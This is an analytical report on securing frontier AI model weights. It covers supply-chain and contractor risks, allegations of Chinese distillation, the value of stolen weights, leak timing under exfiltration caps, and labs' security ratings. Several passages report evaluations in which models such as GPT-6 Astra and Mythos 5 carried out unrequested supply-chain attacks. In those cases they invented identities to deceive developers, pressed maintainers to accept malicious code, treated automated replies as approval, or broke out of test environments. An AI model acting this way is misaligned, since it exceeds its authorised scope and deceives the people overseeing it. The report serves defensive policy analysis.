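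Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI tools that look for unusual activity. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that Hugging Face switched to running GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines. An outside AI service is also a supplier, and a security team that plans to use one in an emergency should test beforehand whether it will process requests that contain attack data.

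In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered harmful code to open-source projects. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

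Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that requires approval for sensitive actions should ensure that no automatic message can count as approval.

According to AISI, the main limitation of the result is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be true, since a model may overstep less often across ordinary tasks and still finish more of the serious attacks it starts because it is more capable.

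A similar attempt has already happened outside a simulation. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an AISI report on 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

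The people behind the XZ backdoor seem to have used the same kind of pressure on a maintainer, and it took them years. Software agents could apply it to many projects at once. If 99 out of 100 maintainers refused, an attacker who approached 500 projects would still get code into about five of them. AI also helps attackers find existing flaws in suppliers' products. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network in every completed run, though no human defenders were watching it.

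### Chips, servers and cooling equipment

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's accelerators. Other companies build the servers, and others supply the power equipment, cooling and locks. An AI developer has little choice of chip supplier because few companies can make the chips, but it has more choice about everything else.

Accidental flaws in this equipment are well documented. A breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte revealed firmware flaws that put millions of data-centre servers at risk. Researchers have also found a serious flaw in a remote-management feature built into Intel chips. Firmware starts before the operating system and stays in place when an administrator reinstalls all other software, so an intruder who gets into it can be very hard to remove.

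Intelligence agencies have also bought a supplier outright. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption of the devices it sold so that they could read the classified messages of dozens of countries for decades. The customers could have examined the machines, but apparently never learned enough to stop buying them.

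The evidence for secretly altered server hardware is much weaker. RAND mentions allegations that Chinese tampering gave access to the servers of leading American companies and government suppliers. Bloomberg published the best-known version in 2018, and Apple, Amazon and the server maker Supermicro all denied it. RAND also treats China's use of Huawei and ZTE to infiltrate American operations as an allegation. A state with influence over a factory could plausibly carry out such an attack, but a developer deciding where to spend its money has better evidence that ordinary firmware flaws are dangerous.

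Limits on outgoing traffic would still apply to an altered chip unless the network equipment had also been tampered with, so the chip might do more damage by leaking a decryption key than by sending out the weights.

Building equipment may be the most neglected part of the supply chain. Thieves who attacked the American retailer Target broke into the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning, used that company's access to get into Target's network, and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. National security experts told RAND that low-tech infrastructure is full of such weaknesses. Data centres depend heavily on cooling, so maintenance companies often have a remote connection to the cooling controls.

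An attacker who controls the cooling can also cause an emergency. RAND warns that a capable operation might disrupt an important service so that staff, rushing to repair the service, bypass a defence, for instance by connecting an outside device to an isolated network. Keeping the cooling controls on a separate network reduces the first danger, while the second requires repair procedures that staff have already rehearsed.

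### Contractors with accounts

Some vendors, such as the service that stores a company's source code, have permanent access to its data. Others are hired for one job, such as configuring servers or cutting the cloud bill, and may keep their accounts afterward.

Hackers based in China got into the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of SF-86 forms, on which applicants for security clearances describe their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. An AI company's payroll or background-check provider holds some of the same information. The provider doesn't have the model weights, but a foreign intelligence service could use its files to decide which employee to approach.

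In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors. This gave the group potential access to 366 companies. Those companies could not easily have prevented this, because the weak point was their supplier's supplier. According to press reports that RAND cites, the Stuxnet attackers also went through suppliers, compromising five vendors before they reached the Iranian site.

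Frontier developers also hire companies to write training examples and grade models' answers. These vendors can work through a text interface without access to the weights. They may still learn which abilities a developer is working on, and a hostile vendor could tamper with the examples. Training secrets can easily leak this way, but stealing the weights would require a much more serious mistake by the developer.

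Outside evaluators are a harder case because they often use the strongest models with some protections switched off. OpenAI describes a test in which AISI turned off the filters against cyber misuse and gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access so that it could download tools. AISI meant the model to attack only a simulated network, but had not told it how it was allowed to use the internet. The model took two unsanctioned actions. Help Net Security reported that Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations after a misconfiguration left another third-party test environment connected to the internet. In October AISI published the security changes it had made to its evaluations and described the work that remained.

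A thief who takes over an evaluator's account may be able to use a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version, but does not get the weights. Evaluators should get accounts that expire when the test ends, on machines that the developer can monitor. They will object to some of the monitoring, because an evaluator whose every step is visible to the developer is less independent.

### What the remedies would cost

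RAND's requirements become much stricter between SL3 and SL5. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what each level would mean for a company that develops and sells models.

| Level | Main measures for suppliers | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | An inventory of all software; as little outside code as possible near the weights; careful choice of hardware; suppliers whose security matches the company's own | Some staff time; fewer vendors to choose from |
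| SL4 | Only approved programs may run; verifiable build records for all software; audited code in the hardware of staff devices; vetting of investors | Slower research; many products ruled out |
| SL5 | Software and hardware only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source; mathematical proof that key hardware components behave as designed | Rewriting much of the software; probably years of work |

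The SL3 inventory takes little effort for the benefit it brings. When somebody announces that a package is malicious, the company can find every machine that has it and start replacing the credentials those machines held, though the inventory doesn't prevent tampering. Getting suppliers to match the company's own security is much harder. The company can demand this of a small consultancy that wants its business, but it has little influence over Nvidia or the volunteers who maintain a free package.

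At SL4, RAND asks that all software meet Level 3 of SLSA, a public standard for how suppliers build programs. The supplier has to build each program on a protected system that produces a signed record of the source code and the build process. This requirement is aimed at attacks like SolarWinds, in which the source code was sound but intruders altered the build system's output. It offers less protection against attacks like XZ Utils, where the person releasing the software was the attacker.

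At SL4, RAND wants programs to be approved, especially for sandboxes, and the Hugging Face breach supports that emphasis. But an approved list alone might not have stopped the breach, because OpenAI had chosen the program that the agents exploited. A fixed collection of packages on a server with no outside connection would have blocked the agents' route, though researchers would have had to wait whenever they needed a new package.

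The delay caused by package reviews matters more than the reviewers' wages. If 1,000 researchers each request one new package a month and each review takes two hours, the reviews take 2,000 hours a month. That is about 12 full-time reviewers, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But if the queue lasts a week, every researcher loses momentum once a month, and some will look for a way around the review.

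Today, a frontier developer could meet the SL5 hardware rule only by deciding that Nvidia and TSMC, or equivalent companies, count as extremely reliable. Most developers could not make advanced chips themselves, and even Google, which designs its own AI chips, relies on outside manufacturers. The software rule is more achievable for the small program that RAND wants inside the protected environment, but hardly achievable for the other software a research company uses.

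### The suppliers behind a public service

A finished inference program needs far fewer outside components than a research environment, where people constantly try new packages. The developer can fix the list of components, build them on a machine with no internet connection and change them only after a review. Public-facing servers could then be harder to reach through a tampered package than researchers' machines, which may hold checkpoints of the same model. The breach at OpenAI began on the research side.

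Serving a model to the public adds other kinds of suppliers, because the company needs thousands more accelerators and more buildings, each with its own cooling contractor and repair crew. A state that has compromised one server maker or maintenance company may get into several of these sites at once. Given RAND's scores, a developer should expect an OC4 operation to get hostile code onto some machine in its network through a supplier, and should concentrate on limiting what that machine can reach.

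Using the same supplier for several defences is a mistake that a company can easily avoid. If the same monitoring program runs on the inference servers, on the gateways that cap outgoing traffic and on the machine that re-checks answers, one altered update reaches all of them, and the defences are no longer independent. A gateway that only counts bytes needs very little software, so the developer can write it in-house or buy it from a company that supplies nothing else in the building.

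Many outside tools are also designed to connect to their makers for updates, licence checks and fault reports, and each connection is another possible way out for the weights. The developer can block these connections and instead collect updates at one point, check them, and then pass them inward. Some vendors will then refuse to provide support, so it is worth asking about this before signing the contract.

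## What a stolen copy would be worth to a state

A government that steals a model's weights gains only the improvement over the AI it could otherwise get through distillation, stolen methods or published models. The better these alternatives are, the less a developer loses when its weights are stolen.

### The American advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of building their models on American ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 these companies have drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

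The alleged distillers were customers who bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them, and used resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. The agencies advise American companies to verify identities and look for accounts that run day and night. They also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers, or sending them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

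Outsiders can't easily check the allegations because the agencies don't provide the logs or account records behind them. For each company, the agencies only list American models and the skills it supposedly wanted from them. Some entries look wrong. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These mistakes don't refute the main charge, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully.

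The most striking claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June but switched it off for much of that month because of the export order, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Moonshot would have had at most a few weeks to use the data, enough to influence the last stage of training but hardly the earlier ones.

The American companies have better evidence because they can see the accounts, though they have a commercial interest in accusing their rivals of copying. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, cited Anthropic's February report in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies through over 24,000 accounts. By September its count had risen to nearly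 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

None of the six companies immediately responded to the advisory (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). In July it had told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Researchers saw a lack of evidence for the distillation claims (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

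### How much distillation delivers

Developers train a model in two main stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text gives the model its basic abilities and takes most of the computing power. Post-training then improves how it handles particular tasks, often with far less data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, while a chip shortage affects pretraining.

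The volumes fit his account. If each of the 200 million exchanges Anthropic counted contained 1,000 words, they would total 200 billion words. Toner puts the text used to train a frontier model at several trillion words, so the exchanges would equal at most a tenth of that. But a small, well-chosen set can help in post-training. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

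The best sign that distillation matters is a Reuters report that stronger safeguards against it had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model and had slowed Moonshot, which switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. The report relies on anonymous people familiar with the companies, and neither company responded.

Sources also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and model design. Toner, who has less at stake than either side, also thought it unlikely to be the main factor.

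Even the officials most alarmed by distillation say that it produces models that trail the originals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that companies that distil "can never get ahead of us", as National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* reported. That is an overstatement, because a company can distil some skills and invent others. Still, a company that distils a model can learn only from the answers to its own questions, whereas a state that stole the weights would have everything the model can do.

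### Why methods are harder to guard than files

The other substitute for the weights is the knowledge of how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's framework for weights to algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights include methods for training a model, improving it after training and running it efficiently.

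They list 44 attack vectors, six of which are specific to insights. These six include elicitation, which means drawing an employee into revealing more than they meant to, and shoulder surfing, which means reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Either could reveal an idea that fits in a few sentences, though not a terabyte of weights. Insights are also spread across code, chat messages, slides and people's memories. A company can keep its weights off every laptop, but it can hardly keep insights from the researchers who need them for their work.

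The 20 experts the RAND team consulted considered human intelligence the biggest threat. They also thought even amateurs could exploit several vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees. The most important defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest security levels, the RAND team adds travel restrictions, a ban on remote work on the insights, and living quarters on site. Many researchers would leave rather than accept these measures, and would take what they know with them.

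Thieves have already taken knowledge of this kind. Toner told the Senate that someone got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took details of how it develops its technology. The files Ding took from Google also described methods and hardware.

The RAND team argues that an insight can be worth more than any single model because a thief can use it in every later one. They did not try to measure this, but some of their figures allow a rough estimate. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A lead of *m* months in methods is therefore worth a factor of

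2^(*m*/8)

in computing power. If China's seven-month lag were entirely a matter of methods, stealing all of them would make its chips go about 1.8 times as far. According to figures cited by Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. With the stolen methods, China's 14% would do the work of about 26%. That is a large gain but would still leave it far behind. The estimate uses an average rate of progress, and a single breakthrough might be worth much more.

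A thief also needs chips, data and skilled people to train a model using an insight. Meanwhile, someone else may find the same idea independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

A model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build it, so the RAND team recommends first securing the weights to a suitable level, then adding measures to protect insights.

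### What a copy adds

The strongest reason for a state short of chips to steal weights is to avoid having to do the pretraining itself. The new American rule on overseas computing begins to apply to data centres with roughly 760 H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, a site with 760 of them would need about ten years to complete the 10²⁶ operations that defined a controlled model under the repealed AI Diffusion Rule. The same site could run dozens of copies of a stolen model on the day the weights arrived.

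The developer also can't control how a stolen copy is used. The filters that block dangerous requests usually run outside the model, so they aren't copied with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse such requests is part of the weights, but someone who holds the weights can train it away. The developer can't read the thief's questions either, which matters to an intelligence service that doesn't want an American company to know what it is working on.

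Open models, whose weights anyone can download, offer the same privacy, and their users can retrain them too. Just Security also cites research suggesting that distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, often lose some of that model's safeguards. So a state that only wants a private, unrestricted model doesn't need to steal one. A stolen frontier model is worth stealing because it is both unrestricted and stronger than the free alternatives.

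Cyber operations are the clearest use for a stolen copy. OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so a customer who distils the public version learns little about them, while a thief with the weights would have them all. An intelligence service could use the model to search for flaws in foreign software without OpenAI seeing the requests. It could also train the model further on its own hacking tools and records of past operations, which it would never send to an American company.

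Theft has its greatest advantage over the substitutes when the model is unreleased, because outsiders cannot distil it and nobody else has had time to react. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and rivals take another seven months to match the public version, a thief who copies it on the first day has a ten-month lead over those rivals. Once a model is public, part of that lead is gone, and the thief's rivals can query the model too.

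### What the thief still needs

A one-terabyte model fits on a single server with eight B200 GPUs and leaves about 460 GB of memory for conversations in progress. The weights alone would fill 13 of the older H100 chips, which have 80 GB each, so a thief would need two eight-chip servers.

A server's output depends on the model and the software. If a server generates 2,000 tokens a second and each software agent needs 50 a second, it could keep 40 agents running around the clock and generate about 170 million tokens a day. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate, this would cost less than $900 a day.

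A national service would need far more servers. OpenAI's 2024 figure of 100 billion words a day is about 133 billion tokens. On the same assumptions, a government would need about 770 servers running continuously to offer its citizens that much, and perhaps twice as many to handle the busiest hours.

| | Covert team | National service |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per day | 170 million | 133 billion |
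| Eight-GPU servers | 1 | 770, or about 1,500 at peak |
| Power for the servers | 14 kilowatts | 11 megawatts, or about 22 at peak |
| Cost per day at half a cent per 1,000 tokens | under $900 | about $670,000 |

Chip controls therefore do little to stop a covert team. They could constrain a national service running on a stolen model, although China already runs large services on its own models and could move some of those chips to the stolen one. But China would have reasons not to, since millions of users would see the stolen model's answers, and the original developer might recognise them and ask Washington for sanctions. A covert team avoids that risk and can still do most of what an intelligence service would want.

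Besides hardware, the thief needs to know how the model's blocks of numbers connect and how the system turns text into tokens. Labels in a stored file often help with this, but a raw copy of a chip's memory may have none. The thief also needs inference software that suits the architecture. Public programs run many published designs but may need changes to run a closed model. The developer's own program and settings are usually on the server that holds the weights, and they are so small that a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow their theft.

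A copy made for one kind of chip may not run well on another. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend processors, and engineers who have adapted their own models to those chips could probably adapt a stolen one, perhaps with some loss of speed. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that China still struggles to provide enough computing capacity for training. Running a finished model takes less capacity than training one.

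Size alone would not stop them either. Reuters' sources say that Z.AI's delayed flagship has roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte each, that makes it three times the size of the terabyte model. A government without such engineers would find this harder, but it might still manage with a few hired specialists, or sell the file to a country that can use it.

### How quickly the advantage fades

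Estimates of the lead a thief could gain depend on what they compare. The seven-month average compares Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that they trail by four to seven months in cyber skills.

Leaking a terabyte through a text service that checks its answers would take about 200 days, or 12 with 16-fold compression. If the lag is four months, a 200-day leak that starts on release day would end 78 days after the lag has closed, when the thief could download a better model for free. A 12-day leak would end with more than three months of the lead left.

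The loss can be expressed as a share. Suppose the copy's advantage shrinks steadily from its full size on release day to nothing when free or domestic models catch up, after *L* days. A thief who finishes on day *t* then gets

(1 − *t*/*L*)²

of the total advantage. The square appears because a late copy is useful for fewer days and is also less far ahead on each of them.

| Leak finishes after | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 14 months |
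|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 days (16-fold compression) | 81% | 89% | 94% |
| 29 days (7-fold compression) | 58% | 75% | 87% |
| 200 days (no compression) | none | 0.4% | 28% |

Few thieves would start on release day. If an intruder needed two months to reach the weights, the 12.5-day leak would yield only about 16% of the advantage with a four-month lag and 43% with a seven-month lag. Compression would also reduce the advantage, because the repaired copy is weaker than the original. If the copy were two months of progress behind the original, a leak that started on release day would yield about a sixth of the advantage with a four-month lag.

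The last column matters because American policy may lengthen the lag. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, according to Reuters' source, and Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. If the gap doubled from seven months to 14, a 200-day leak would go from almost worthless to delivering more than a quarter of the advantage. Weights therefore become a better target as the United States succeeds in blocking distillation and restricting chips. That increases the need to protect the weights, but it is no reason to drop those policies.

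A short lag between open and frontier models also limits what a theft can do for a country with no AI industry. Nevo's estimate of a gain of years now looks too high even there, at least for the model itself, because such a country can download an open model perhaps four months behind. A stolen copy might still teach its engineers things that would have taken them years to learn.

The decay formula works best for ordinary uses, such as writing software or analysing documents, where a better model soon replaces an old one. It understates the danger from cyber operations. An intelligence service might need the stronger model for only a few weeks to find a set of unknown flaws and break into networks it cares about. It could then go on reading its victims' messages long after everyone else had an equally good model. The SolarWinds intruders kept their access for about 14 months, twice the longer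 of the two lags.

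## How well the leading labs are protected now

How much a thief gains depends on how quickly the copy gets out, which depends on how well each company defends its weights. Outsiders seldom learn much about these defences. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the level at which a company should stop criminal groups and insiders but not most state operations.

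### What the December assessments rest on

The newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter. Most of the outlets that relayed its story did not name the assessor, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reported that, according to Anthropic, RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic also disputed how the assessments were characterised. Faisal wrote for a small technology site, so this detail deserves some caution.

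If Anthropic's account is right, the assessors knew the scale as well as anyone, because RAND wrote it, but they could not have tested the defences. They probably relied on published documents and on what people told them, so they could miss protections that a company keeps quiet about, or give credit for announced protections that fail in use. The press accounts do not break the rating down by measure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies fall short on staff access, suppliers or something else. Anthropic spoke only for itself, and RAND may have assessed OpenAI differently.

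Brianna Rosen, one of two former officials who spoke on the record, worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the security of OpenAI and Anthropic. She said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to the Chinese-language 世界新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Her judgement agrees with the rating, but she may have relied on the same material.

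Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Faisal adds that she saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. Neuberger once led intelligence operations at the NSA, so she knows a great deal about what a state can do to a target, but she may know less about the defenses these two labs have installed.

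Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to work together on the problem. OpenAI said that security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). In the replies these outlets reported, neither company claimed it could keep out a capable state.

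The rating was more alarming because two days earlier the NSA had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though American officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign agencies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a thief who obtained such a discovery, or a model that could repeat it, might be able to read messages sent years ago. The write-up of a mathematical discovery may be only a few pages long, and no practical cap on outgoing data would stop it. Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption as soon as possible, which would protect new messages but not those already collected.

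Nobody has reported a theft from either company, and the law gives only modest reason to expect that the public would hear of one. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. Rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges may do more. Since 2023 they have required a company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to *AI #195*, part of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly survey of AI news. The US attorney general can delay a disclosure on national security grounds, and might well do so if a foreign state had stolen a frontier model.

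### What the companies' own documents leave out

In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

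These exclusions resemble those in the 2025 policy, which left out insiders working for a state and state programmes that targeted a single developer. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy as version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy requires Anthropic's security to cover insider threats. For the industry, Anthropic recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and cites RAND's SL4.

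The promise to cover insiders is compatible with the August exclusion of sophisticated ones if the policy covers an angry engineer acting alone but not one trained and equipped by an intelligence service, as an insider sent by a state would be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several changes to the policy since February, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, but none that deals with security against theft.

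The same report covers an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and considers slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A thief gains most by stealing a model before its release, so the gap that Anthropic admits in its defences applies to the files a state would most want. In the part on misaligned models, Anthropic lists weight security, along with sandboxes and code review, as a way to stop its own models from doing harm.

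OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's High and Critical levels, does not use RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that argues for stronger protection of models before release, cites the framework's section 4.4 as an apparent exception among such policies, because there OpenAI accepts that a model in internal use may need more security than a public one. In the 2025 edition, this section covers models at the Critical level and requires extra safeguards while the company is still developing them. It lists outsiders, insiders and misaligned models as the threats. These requirements now apply to GPT-6 Astra.

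OpenAI has since described some of its precautions. According to Fortune (2026), it has restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities and to weights, and has introduced monitoring tools that should alert its security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Thirty minutes would be fast enough for many thefts, since even a heavily compressed copy would take about 90 minutes to steal under the cap that Rinberg described. But the tools monitor for misbehavior by the model, so they may miss an intruder who reads the weights from a server's memory while the model answers customers normally.

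In the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, recommended security levels based on what a model can do: roughly SL2 for models with several kinds of dangerous ability, SL3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. These recommendations were for the whole industry, because Google DeepMind argued that one company's precautions do little good if the others don't take them. They are therefore a weaker promise than a company's statement that it has reached a given level.

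| Company | Level it claims or aims for | Attackers left out | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own ASL-3 standard; recommends SL4 for the whole industry | Sophisticated insiders; states using new chains of zero-days | RAND, without access to internal systems, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Its own High and Critical standards | The 2025 text on Critical models names outsiders, insiders and the model itself, but no grade of attacker | Included in the December rating, assessor not confirmed |
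| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities (2025) | Most state operations, wherever the recommended level is SL2 or SL3 | Not part of the December rating |

Anthropic's risk reports also show why a company's own description of its security is not enough to judge it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse on the platforms where outside contractors rate the model's answers. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's strongest. This access was possible for several weeks, and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

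The contractors used the model but did not get its weights. Anthropic closed the hole in 90 minutes, but only after a stranger pointed it out, and two weeks is long enough for a compressed terabyte to leak through checked traffic, which could take 12.5 days. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than its contractors' accounts. Its February risk report overlooked the platforms, and the company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

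According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, questioned the methods of a later risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Reviewing a company's reasoning about risk is useful, but it doesn't test whether attackers could break into the company's servers.

### Why the next level is expensive

Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it needed to improve "quickly and dramatically" in several areas, including protection against theft and sabotage of its models. The protective measures have been public since Nevo and colleagues published them in 2024.

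Moving from SL3 to SL4 means having four independent barriers instead of two, and using hardware where the company had relied on software. A team can do much of this without involving the researchers. It can install gateways that cap outgoing data, and move the model into confidential computing, which slows it by a few per cent. Keeping the barriers independent is harder, because it takes separate teams and suppliers, and people with the right skills are scarce. The change researchers notice most is that only approved programs may run.

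SL5 requires eight barriers and the isolation of every copy of the weights that does not serve customers. Engineers who now test new versions at their desks would have to go to a guarded room, where tools that need the internet would not work. Rosen said the companies need isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and restricted staff access. She warned that these changes would slow fine-tuning and other improvements to models, at a real economic cost.

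To improve security, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and put strict limits on its developers' computers, a spokesman said, according to ynet. In September, Fortune reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems. The two groups may overlap.

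The engineers would be a smaller burden than the delay. Even at an assumed million dollars each, 150 of them would cost $150 million a year, while training a leading model takes billions. Six weeks of delay is about a fifth of the seven months by which American models lead Chinese ones on average. It could also affect competition between American companies. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a leading index of model abilities in November, so a delay of that length could decide which company has the better product.

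A delay of this kind sets a company back once, whereas slower research delays every new model. If SL5 working practices cut a company's research speed by 10%, a model that would have taken 12 months to build would take 13.3, and after three models the company would be four months behind. That may explain why companies will postpone a training run and reassign staff but are slow to put their researchers in a guarded room.

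Some of what companies spent on security in 2026 was also meant to contain their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI announced many of their new controls after their own agents had broken out of test environments. Cutting outbound traffic hinders both agents and spies. But a scanner that blocks a model's attempt to escape doesn't stop a bribed engineer, so a company can spend heavily on containment and still be exposed to theft.

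Competition weakens the incentive further, because a state can choose which company to steal from. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the risks are independent, the state has a 49% chance of getting at least one model. If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, that chance falls only to 37%. If all three do, it falls to 6%. In practice, one company's effort would reduce the chance even less, since a state that failed there would try harder elsewhere.

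Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy, saying that some safeguards "are difficult for one company to achieve alone". It said the old policy had worked for other safeguards and had pushed the company to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers. A company can add such filters to its own product whatever its rivals do. The new version drops the promise to slow down or stop if Anthropic cannot show that the risk is acceptable, and it includes an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

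Mowshowitz concluded that nothing in the new policy is really a commitment, since Anthropic can change it at any time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom he cites, suggested that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance has largely failed if the company does not meet the standards it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead. By that measure, the August risk report counts against Anthropic, because the company recommends SL4 and admits that it can't keep out the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. The postponed training run counts in its favour, though only Anthropic knows how much of the delay it would have needed anyway.

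A company suffers only part of the harm when its model weights are stolen. If an intelligence service runs a stolen copy in secret, the developer keeps its customers, and the people whose networks the service breaks into suffer most of the harm. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security, even if its managers take the danger seriously.

### Who should make it happen

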